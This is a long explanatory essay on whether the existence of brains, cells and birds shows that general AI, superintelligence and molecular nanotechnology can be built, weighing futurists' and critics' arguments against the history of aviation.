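# "It exists in nature": how futurists argue for general AI and nanotechnology, and how far the argument holds

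## The argument from nature, its terms and its users

The argument from nature is the inference that people can build a thing because nature already contains it, or contains something that does the same job. Futurists use it mostly for general AI and molecular nanotechnology. General AI is an artificial system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, and its natural example is the human brain. Molecular nanotechnology is the use of molecule-sized machines to build objects to exact atomic specifications. Its natural example is the living cell, where molecular machines already copy genes, build proteins and contract muscles.

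The plainest published statement of the premise is in a paper about space travel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) asks whether a civilisation could launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach, and therefore how surprising it is that nobody has seen any aliens. The probes depend on technologies that nobody has, so the two Oxford researchers needed a rule for deciding which to allow. They assumed that, over the long term, "anything possible in the natural world can also be done ...", and that "any task that can be performed, can be automated". On this basis they treated AI and self-replicating machines as plausibly available to humans "over the next few millennia".

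They defend the copying assumption in one sentence: humans have generally been successful at copying or co-opting nature. They support the automation assumption with humans' record of automating processes and a self-replicating lunar factory that NASA designed in 1980. If machines can build more machines, they reason, scale alone is no obstacle, and even taking a planet apart requires only time, equipment and energy.

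Armstrong and Sandberg also take some of their numbers from nature. To estimate how heavy a replicator must be, they take 500 tons as an upper limit, from a 1980 probe design by Robert Freitas, and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg as a lower limit, from a proposed molecular machine that nobody knows how to build. Natural replicators fall within this range of some 23 orders of magnitude. A bacterium weighs well under a trillionth of a gram, and a small acorn, which grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns, weighs about one gram. They settle on 30 grams for the replicator, including the AI and the manipulator arms. A probe on an asteroid would, however, lack the soil, water and air that an acorn uses. They admit this, but reply that roots already extract materials from all sorts of surroundings and that the probe would carry tools nature lacks, such as lasers.

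People who repeat the premise tend to leave out two of the paper's qualifications. First, Armstrong and Sandberg do not insist on robots or software, and would accept modified animal brains or cells programmed through synthetic biology. This makes their assumption much safer, but much less informative about computers. Second, they describe their method as exploratory engineering, which means working out which techniques known physics permits and future people could plausibly reach. They write that showing a nanotechnological device is compatible with physics is "the easy part", while estimating when, how and if anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task".

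### Definitions

Authors disagree about what counts as general AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a standard model of human intelligence. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system that excels at some abilities but does very badly at others would not qualify, because this definition requires parity across all ten.

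Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In Hassabis and Manyika's conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including those of the greatest scientists. One test he suggests is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Both definitions use the human mind as the standard for general intelligence, which guarantees that nature contains an example of it.

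"Nanotechnology" in its broad sense covers carbon nanotubes, DNA folded into shapes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. None of these allows programmable manufacture of large objects with atomic precision. Molecular nanotechnology is the more ambitious project that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler made famous. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler (1992) describes it as "building systems to complex atomic specifications". Its central device is the molecular assembler, which *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* defines as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Making or breaking chemical bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis.

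In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something exists but need not show how to construct it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, discuss an example from AI, a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will find such a network.

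Futurists have borrowed the phrase "existence proof" to mean an actual instance that shows a thing is possible. Hassabis, for example, calls the human brain the only existence proof of general intelligence that we know of. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil stretches the phrase further. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, he credits Drexler's thesis with "extensive existence proofs" for each main component of an assembler, though he grants that nobody has fully specified a design. A component worked out on paper may be good evidence that physics permits it, but it is a different kind of evidence from a brain or a bacterium, which anyone can observe at work.

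### Four grades of "possible"

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "possible", which people use in at least four senses of increasing strength.

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Travel faster than light is logically possible, although known physics forbids it. A thing is physically possible, or feasible in principle, if it is compatible with the known laws of physics. The tiny replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg took as their lower limit counts as physically possible because its design breaks no law they know of, though they say that no current engineering pathway leads to it.

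Possibility by human engineering also requires a sequence of steps that people could carry out to make the thing. Physicists can turn other metals into gold in particle accelerators, but only in minute quantities and at a cost far above the price of gold, so they have no reason to make it this way. The most demanding grade, achievable in practice, adds a cost that someone will pay and a date. Human insulin reached this grade in 1982, when a drug company began to sell insulin made by bacteria that carried the human gene.

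A natural example establishes the two weaker grades, because anything that exists is free of contradiction and breaks no law of physics. The argument's users and critics disagree about how far such an example supports the two stronger grades.

### The argument in steps

With X standing for the thing in question, the full argument runs as follows.

1. Nature contains X.
2. X is physical: it works by the laws of physics and nothing else.
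3. People can reproduce what is physical, or make something that does the same job.
4. So people will build X.
5. So people will build X by a given date.

Steps 1 and 2 yield the conclusion that a technology is physically possible. Step 3 adds that people could engineer it, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume outright. Taken literally, this is a very strong claim, because it implies that people could also build stars and mountain ranges. They support it inductively, on the grounds that people have copied nature often enough before.

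Step 4 replaces "can" with "will", which requires somebody to want the thing and pay for it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humanity has "a collective burning desire" to colonise the universe, work out what would follow, and return to motives near the end of the paper. Step 5 adds a number of years. The earlier steps don't provide one, so anyone who offers a date has to base it on something else, such as a trend in computing power.

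### Who uses it, and how far they go

Drexler brought the argument to nanotechnology. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) proposed designing proteins as a path to machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision. *The future of nanotechnology*, a later essay in *Physics World*, calls the cell's many sophisticated small machines his "most compelling argument" that the project must be possible. It adds that Drexler had rather different machines in mind, with tiny cogs, gears and bearings made of hard materials like diamond.

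For general AI, Kurzweil treats the brain as something to reverse-engineer. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he expects engineers to extract the methods of hundreds of brain regions and write functionally equivalent algorithms, without copying every neuron. He takes the argument to step 5, predicting human-level software around 2030. The roboticist Hans Moravec also predicted dates, using estimates of how much computation a brain performs. The philosopher David Chalmers was more interested in the form of the reasoning and laid it out in explicit premises.

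The physicist David Deutsch stops earlier, accepting step 4 but not step 5. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades but that AGI "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's recorded talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, describes his view of AGI as "inevitable but very hard", with no sign that it is imminent.

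Hassabis, who runs an AI laboratory, takes the brain as evidence that general AI is possible, but treats when it will arrive as a separate question. He told Manyika that today's systems were not close to AGI and that a few major breakthroughs might still be missing. He said it was an open empirical question whether larger versions of those systems would suffice. By June 2026 he sounded more confident. McDowell (2026) reports him telling an audience at Stanford that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a supposed period when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

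### Where critics object

Sceptics fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that the technology is impossible, some that it is possible but far off, and some that it is possible by a different route from the one its advocates describe. Sceptics in any of these camps may accept that brains and cells are entirely physical.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny step 1 for general intelligence, although it looks the hardest step to deny. They argue that evolution fitted people for a narrow set of tasks, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, whom ordinary software beats easily. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything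 computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder's group answered that real brains have little of all three. The dispute is mostly about the word "general". If X is the range of things people can do, nature plainly contains it, and Goldfeder and his co-authors themselves expect machines that can learn to outdo people at anything important. They belong to the "other route" camp, and recommend systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world behaves.

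In nanotechnology the corresponding objection goes deeper, because it concerns what the natural machines are like. Most of the cell's machines work by chance motion and tolerate errors, so they are poor evidence that engineers can simply shrink gears and bearings to molecular size. An exception is the rotary motor that bacteria use to swim, which looks like human engineering on a minute scale. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* describes its axle and rings.

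Landgrebe and Smith dispute step 3. As strict materialists, they accept that the brain is physical, and they grant that a computer could run an adequate model of a brain if someone supplied one. But they argue that nobody will, because that would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

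They also do not think that learning from data solves the problem, because human life is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history can differ from the average over many. They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average wealth over all players grows by 5 percent a round, while the typical player loses about 5 percent a round, since the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is about 0.95. They conclude that a system trained on past samples is not guaranteed to cope with situations from a different distribution.

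This is a serious objection to copying a brain from its equations. It is a weaker objection to making something that does the same job, since evolution produced brains without a model of one. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains respond adequately to unprecedented situations and predict that trained machines will not. The lack of a guarantee that machines will respond adequately does not show that they will fail to.

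*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also objects to step 3, arguing that consciousness may affect what people do. If it does, and if it depends on a living, metabolising body, then some human capabilities are beyond any system that only manipulates symbols. The paper presents the first of these conditions only as a possibility. Its argument applies to computers, but would not apply to the programmed cells and altered animal brains that Armstrong and Sandberg allow.

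Other sceptics object more to the believers' certainty than to any single step in the argument. Byron Reese, a technology writer, asked most of the hundred-odd guests on his AI podcast whether general AI was possible and when it would arrive, and described their answers in an essay for VentureBeat. All but four said it was possible, and their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from five years to 500. When he asked how they could be so sure about something nobody knew how to build, they usually answered that people are intelligent machines, so it must be possible to build intelligent machines. Only about 15 percent of his general audiences said they believed they were machines. Reese calls general AI "an unproven hypothesis, not an obvious scientific truth".

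Reese has found a real gap, but his guests were not contradicting themselves, because one can be nearly certain that physics permits something and have no idea when anyone will make it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, found similar confidence about a different target, computer systems with subjective experience. The median estimate that these are possible in principle was 90 percent, and the most common answer was 100 percent. Reese also concedes more than he has to when he writes that if people are machines, general intelligence in machines is "inevitable". This argument goes directly from step 2 to step 4, leaving out whether people can find a way to build it and whether anyone will pay for it.

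## What a natural example can and cannot establish

The secure part of the argument from nature is its counterexample. Whatever exists is possible, so a single working brain refutes the claim that physics forbids human-level intelligence. We don't need to understand the brain to know this, just as people knew the Sun could shine long before anyone knew how.

The existence of brains refutes only those claims of impossibility that would also rule out brains. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computing machine can reproduce human thought. A brain is no counterexample, because Penrose does not think that it is a computing machine in the ordinary sense. He does accept that it is a mechanical system, though one that relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replies that engineers might therefore build a machine that uses the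 same processes. This reply defends the claim that people can make an artificial mind, but concedes that the mind might not run on an ordinary computer.

The refutation also requires the brain to be entirely physical. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours this but does not consider it settled. If behaviour depends partly on a non-physical process that people can neither imitate nor create, human-level AI may be impossible even though humans exist.

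A brain demonstrates intelligence only under the conditions in which brains work. It consists of wet tissue, runs on about 20 watts, sits in a body and needs years of upbringing. Engineers may be able to do without some of these conditions, but the existence of brains does not show which ones.

### From the brain to an artefact

Grown neural tissue is the closest to the natural example of the artefacts that might match a human mind. Laboratories already grow pea-sized clumps of human brain tissue from stem cells. To turn such a clump into a mind, people would have to supply whatever the womb, the body and childhood supply, and the existence of brains does not prove that they can. But the material would be the same as nature's, and it is hard to imagine a law of physics that permits a brain in a skull and forbids one in a tank. Biological reproduction is the limiting case, where there is no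 gap between the natural example and what people make. Chalmers points out that it is already a standard method of creating human-level intelligence.

A digital emulation keeps the brain's organisation but changes the material. A sceptic can object that a thing's existence does not show that it could have arisen in any other way, let alone that a computer could simulate it perfectly. Even a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, cannot be simulated perfectly. Its motion is chaotic, so the smallest error in measuring its starting position grows until the simulated pendulum and the real one swing quite differently.

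The objection is right about perfect simulation, but emulation does not require it. Chalmers defines emulation as simulating internal processes in enough detail to "replicate approximate patterns of behavior". A simulated double pendulum meets this standard. It soon departs from the path of any particular pendulum, but it keeps swinging as double pendulums do. Likewise, an emulated mathematician need not have the same thoughts as the original at a given moment, as long as she can still prove theorems. To show that chaos rules out emulation, the sceptic would need a more specific claim, such as that intelligence depends on chaotic cascades in the brain and that rounding off the activity of neurons destroys them.

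The sceptic may add that people normally simulate a thing to understand or predict it, not to replace it, and that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. This objection is weaker for thinking, because the useful product of thinking is mostly information, and a simulated calculator gives correct sums. Emulation therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis. It depends on a computer being able to reproduce what neurons do, and the existence of brains does not show that one can.

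The objection is strongest for software that shares neither the brain's material nor its organisation. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can produce general intelligence, but this doesn't prove that a given kind of program can. It is still evidence, because an organ that runs on 20 watts shows that general intelligence doesn't inherently require vast amounts of power or an enormous machine. Success by another route is therefore more likely than it would be if brains didn't exist.

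The sceptic can also question whether the brain supports the hopes and fears people have about general AI, such as runaway self-improvement. Few people worry that humans will make themselves more and more intelligent in this way. The usual explanation is that improving a brain would require surgery to rearrange its neurons, whereas improving a program only requires changing what is in a computer's memory. But this explanation relies on a difference between brains and computers, and every such difference weakens the inference from one to the other. Anyone who expects machines to go far beyond people therefore needs evidence from machines rather than from the brain.

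### A calculation with three factors

The claim that people will build general AI by some date T combines three claims, so its probability is a product of three factors:

*P(built by T) = P(physically possible) × P(reachable by human methods, given possible) × P(pursued to success by T, given reachable)*

"Built" here means built in any artificial form, such as tissue or software. If the target were specifically a digital computer, the brain's existence would not settle even the first factor.

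Suppose someone who has never heard of brains thinks there is a 50 percent chance that physics allows human-level intelligence. If it does, she gives a 60 percent chance that human methods could reach it, and if they could, a 40 percent chance that people would pursue it and succeed by 2100. These figures are only illustrative. She then learns that brains exist.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
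| Physically possible | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reachable, given possible | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pursued to success by 2100, given reachable | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Built by 2100 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Her estimate doubles, and the first factor cannot raise it any further. If she were unsure whether each of the other factors was 0.3 or 0.9, their product could be from 0.09 to 0.81, and looking at more brains would not narrow that range. Someone who had already put physical possibility at 95 percent would learn almost nothing, because their final estimate would rise by only about a twentieth.

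A natural example may raise the second factor too, because it gives researchers something to study and copy. How much it helps varies from case to case. The brain, for example, is hard to copy because nobody fully understands how it works.

By this formula, even someone certain that general AI is physically possible can be 95 percent sure it will exist by a given date only if the other two factors multiply to 0.95. If those factors are equal, each must be about 97.5 percent.

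Chalmers's own estimates show how little the first factor has to do with dates. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, yet he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Both estimates rest on the same view of what physics permits. If he gave the second factor 0.9, and "surprised" meant a chance of one in five, his third factor would be about 0.22 for 2040 and more than 0.55 for 2100. The existence of brains does not explain that difference.

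People can easily set the second factor too low by considering only one route. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program directly, and doubts only that the last will succeed. If four independent routes each had a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 76 percent. The real routes are not independent, however, because a shared obstacle could block several at once.

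The third factor, whether anyone has enough reason to build the thing, is easy to forget. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the Harvard psychologist Pinker recalls the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. He expects that nobody will ever build them because, although physics permits them, they would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. He also asks what engineering or economic reason anyone would have to duplicate an entire human being. Companies already invest billions in pursuing general AI, which makes an attempt more likely than with the vacuum cleaner but does not guarantee success.

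The boundary between the second and third factors is not sharp. Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. He admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity never existed. Similarly, a machine that cost more than the world economy could count as unreachable or as reachable but never pursued. Either choice is acceptable as long as nobody counts the same obstacle twice.

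### Whether the human mind is an example of general intelligence

The calculation assumes that a human mind is an example of what people hope to build, but Goldfeder's group denies this. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public dispute over this in December 2025 between Hassabis and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and member of the group. LeCun called human generality "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess because searching many possible lines of play takes more speed and memory than a brain has.

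LeCun has also proposed a thought experiment, quoted at length in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently scrambled the order of the fibres. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other children. The visual part of the brain has mostly local connections, which suit an arrangement where neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring points of the image. A learner that could learn anything equally well would not need that arrangement.

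Nobody has tried this, so it remains a prediction. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on a weakness found in experiments. People are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than the shortest. When looking for the longest, they do worse than even a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

Hassabis, who called brains "extremely general", conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. To support his claim about what a brain could learn in theory, he compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. He also reinterpreted the chess example, saying he was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

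The comparison with a Turing machine is weak evidence for Hassabis's view. An old home computer also approximates a Turing machine, and with unlimited time and memory it could learn any computable pattern by trying one program after another until one fitted the data. For most interesting patterns, the search would take longer than the Sun will last. Brains are remarkable because they learn quickly, but as LeCun points out, they do so only on some kinds of problem. The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence, because it shows that brains can learn tasks far removed from those they evolved to perform.

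Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. It shows that any two learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so no method is best for every problem. But as Chollet notes in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, this average gives every possible problem equal weight, and the problems that matter in a universe with our physics are a much narrower set. The theorem therefore does not rule out a mind that is good at everything people have a use for.

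Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a simpler reply from LeCun's critics, that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a machine like a calculator. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun says real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. People do fairly well by that test, which makes the critics' reply harder for him to dismiss.

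LeCun objects more to the term "AGI" than to the forecast. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said that his colleagues at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him accepting that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

The definition still matters, because nature contains no example of general intelligence under definitions that require more than human ability. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail this test, since software can estimate a person's age and sex from a retinal image and, he argues, unaided people cannot learn to do so. Under his definition, AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

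Goldfeder's group proposes the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The group would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. No animal exceeds humans at every human task, so this goal also lacks the existence proof that a human-level goal has. The group rejects some rival definitions as infeasible because no finite system could perform well on every computable task. Its own definition avoids that problem because it requires the ability to learn and covers only important or useful tasks, although the group leaves "useful" undefined. This removes one reason to think the goal is impossible, but it does not provide a natural example.

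### Beyond the human level

Superintelligence, an artificial system far above the best humans across most cognitive tasks, is even further from anything in nature. Chalmers's standard is a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) points out that no natural intelligence is orders of magnitude greater than ours, so no existing case proves that one is possible. The essay accepts that minds are physical and predicts that people will eventually build one. But it suggests that a compact, flexible intelligence running on 20 watts may have to be slow and wet, and that other designs may have different disadvantages.

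Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and would recognise on sight, but which are imaginary and correspond to no single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson replies that this was once true of nuclear bombs and digital computers. A sceptic in the 19th century could reasonably have asked why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. Aaronson is right that absence from nature does not prove a thing impossible, and Drexler makes the same point about nanotechnology. But this only removes an objection, so the case for superintelligence has to rest on other evidence.

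Some of that evidence comes from differences between people. Aaronson describes a superintelligence as being as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann, in insight and understanding, as von Neumann was beyond an average person. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why Pinker would not extend the scale beyond humans like this, since he accepts that a general factor accounts for much of the variation in human test scores. Pinker answered that the factor is like a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, he argued, but that correlation does not explain how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". He is right that the correlation between test scores does not explain how minds work. But differences between people do show that average human intelligence is not the maximum possible, though they do not show how far the maximum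 is above the most intelligent people.

Aaronson therefore relies more on the limits under which brains evolved. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult has to carry the brain around, and food supplies only so much energy. Nor did evolution select people for skill at algebraic number theory. A machine in a building can be much larger and use far more energy, so the human brain is unlikely to be close to the best that physics allows. This weakens the suggestion that a brain's slowness is unavoidable, because much of the difficulty comes from fitting so much into a small, cool organ. The argument does not show how much intelligence the extra space and energy would add.

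#### Speed, copying and memory

Other arguments start from what computers already do well. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* describes a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this would take hundreds of human-level minds, each running about 160 million times faster than a person but not thinking in any new way. However, much of the Manhattan Project's time went into building factories and separating uranium, and faster thinking would not have sped up those physical processes. Speed would help most in work that is mostly thought, such as mathematics.

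Software could share skills by copying them, whereas people have to teach them, and each person can learn only a small fraction of what humanity knows. Yampolskiy argues that an AI could in principle combine the abilities of many separate programs and would then outperform any individual on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Goldfeder and his co-authors caution that training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Yampolskiy's system could avoid this by keeping its programs separate, but it would then have to select the right one for an unfamiliar problem. Identical copies would also have the same weaknesses, so a thousand of them may be less useful than a thousand different experts.

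Extra memory helps in some domains. If LeCun is right about why people play chess badly, a machine with more memory and a faster search should beat them, and chess programs do. But Pinker points out that in the 1970s a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human, and that this does nothing to cure cancer. Speed and memory help a system much more when it already understands the problem.

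These arguments combine observations of brains, which show that human-level understanding is possible, with observations of computers, which show that speed, copying and large memories are possible. Nothing in nature has all of these at once. A working brain emulation would have them if it ran on fast enough hardware, but then the whole argument would depend on whether emulation works.

#### Chalmers's extension premise

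Chalmers offers a more general argument, which he calls the extension premise. A method is extendible, in his sense, if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If people create human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it, and doing so will produce AI above the human level. Both consequences follow from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that first succeeds will be extendible.

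Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, as having more children does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible on its own either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. The methods that are easiest to extend are therefore the least like nature, so the natural example supports them least. Chalmers argues that an emulation would still help indirectly, since researchers could speed it up, modify it, or study it to find a better method.

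An opponent can also say that humans are at a limit. Perhaps no system could be much more intelligent than we are, or there is no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. Humans might also be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds these suggestions implausible. He would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to exhausting the vast space of possible computations, but he admits that he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible.

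Even if the first step above the human level is easy, reaching superintelligence may take many more. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent system can design a proportionately better successor. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, if such a scale makes sense. But he also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains would then continue forever but never total more than about 21 percent. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum gain at every step, but he accepted that his case may largely depend on whether real systems behave that way.

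A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of the argument. If people trained a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, she could train even better teachers, and education would improve without end. Nobody expects this, partly because students' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. A defender, Chalmers notes, can say that AI design is different because designers can change the system itself. That reply depends on how machines respond to redesign, and human brains provide no evidence about that.

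## How flight, nitrogen fixation and fusion turned out

Step 3 of the argument, that people can reproduce physical things or make something that does the same job, relies on people's record of doing so. Armstrong and Sandberg write that humans have been "quite successful at copying or co-opting nature", but they list no cases. Flight, nitrogen fixation and fusion make a good test, because nobody doubts that birds fly, that soil bacteria make fertiliser or that the Sun shines by fusion. People now fly routinely and make millions of tonnes of ammonia. They first fused nuclei in a laboratory in 1934 but still have no fusion power plant.

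### Flight

The Wright brothers began with the argument from nature. Orville Wright recalls in *How We Made the First Flight* that a book about birds caught their interest in the spring of 1899. They saw nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale and use. They were thinking mostly of gliding and soaring, which a bird can do without using its muscles.

Sceptics doubted that flight would work at a larger scale. Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, granted that a model bird would fly if it weighed no more than a real one and moved its wings in the same way. But in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he objected that size makes flight harder. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He saw the same limit in animals, since most fliers are small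 insects and the largest, the condor, was said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal. He predicted that the first successful flying machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

Newcomb's geometry was right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 1.4 times as fast. This takes about 11 times the power if drag grows in proportion to weight, but Newcomb reckoned that a doubled engine would supply less than eight times. Engineers therefore needed engines with more power for their weight. The Wrights' petrol engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kg.

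Newcomb also thought that a machine able to carry a man would need a new metal or a new force. The metal would have to be so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh close to a ton, but it would bend. The Wrights made their wings stiff without a new metal by stretching cloth over wooden frames and bracing the two wings against each other with struts and wires.

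In October 1903 Newcomb added that nobody had explained how an aeroplane could land. He argued that speed alone holds the machine up, so a pilot who slowed down would fall (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). Birds do refute this objection, because a gliding bird also depends on its speed and still lands safely. It tilts its wings upwards as it slows, which maintains the lift until it is almost on its perch. By October 1903 the Wrights had also landed their gliders hundreds of times.

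Newcomb ruled out flight only by known means, though people often remember him as having called it impossible. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as saying that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying people long distances. Today in Science History quotes another line from his October 1903 article, where he thought it quite likely that natural forces discovered in the twentieth century would let people fly between continents faster than any bird. He accepted that flight was feasible in principle but was wrong about what engineers could do with the means they already had.

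#### The New York Times and its ten million years

On 7 October 1903 a piloted aircraft built by Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac when it was launched. Two days later the New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which used birds to estimate how long success would take. The editors supposed that evolution might need 1,000 years to give easy flight to a bird with rudimentary wings, and 10,000 years for a bird with none. They estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need between one million and ten million years to make a machine fly. They thought a machine would take longer because a bird helps the process along by trying to fly, while the matter in a machine is passive.

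The Wrights flew on 17 December, 69 days after the editorial, and their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. The editors had guessed how long birds took to evolve flight, and their guesses were much too short. They also had no basis for assuming that engineers would need a thousand times longer. The Wrights had drawn encouragement from the same example of birds, but they had also tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and could draw on decades of work on engines. Nothing in the history of birds showed how much time such methods would save, so better figures for birds would not have corrected the forecast.

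The editorial made one sensible engineering point, which was to separate what physics allows from what people can make. The editors assumed that Langley's calculations were right and blamed the failure on the gap between a design and what workshops could build from real materials. But they had no way to tell how close other builders were to closing that gap.

#### What engineers copied

*Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (Harvey, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) traces how much aviation owes to birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied storks and built the first successful hang glider. His book on bird flight contains the first written version of the standard equation for a wing's lift. He later tried flapping wings, and he died after losing control of a glider.

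Control was the problem the Wrights worked on hardest. In a letter of May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur tells the engineer he thinks buzzards regain their balance in a gust by twisting the rear edge of one wing tip up and the other down, which makes them roll about the line from head to tail. The brothers built a machine whose wings twisted in a similar way, but Harvey and colleagues note that they disagreed about whether buzzards had inspired it. The quotation page *Orville Wright* includes a remark from a 1966 book in which Orville compares learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician. Once you know the trick, he says, you notice things you missed before. If that is how it happened, birds mainly helped the brothers check an idea they already had.

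Engineers made most of their later progress by abandoning the bird's design, in which the wings provide lift, thrust and steering. An aeroplane has fixed wings for lift, a propeller or jet for thrust and separate movable surfaces for control, so engineers can improve each part without redesigning the others. Flapping also becomes impractical at large sizes, because the air flows differently around big wings and the forces on the flapping mechanism grow. The first human-powered aircraft to fly straight and level by flapping its wings had a wingspan of 32 metres and flew more than a century after the Wrights.

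Flapping works well at small sizes, and engineers have built flapping robots as small as insects. The smallest flying insects are still smaller than any aircraft, while the largest aircraft have far wider wingspans than any animal that ever lived. Engineers did not need to understand animal flight fully before they could build aircraft. Biologists proposed one of the main ways insects produce high lift only in 1973, four years after the first Moon landing, and they drew partly on theory from aeronautics.

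#### Whether aircraft are better than birds

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten machines to see how engineers perform against evolution. It measured efficiency in two ways, as distance travelled per unit of energy and as weight times distance per unit of energy. The table gives some of the group's mean estimates, along with its single figures for the Zephyr S.

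| | Weight × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

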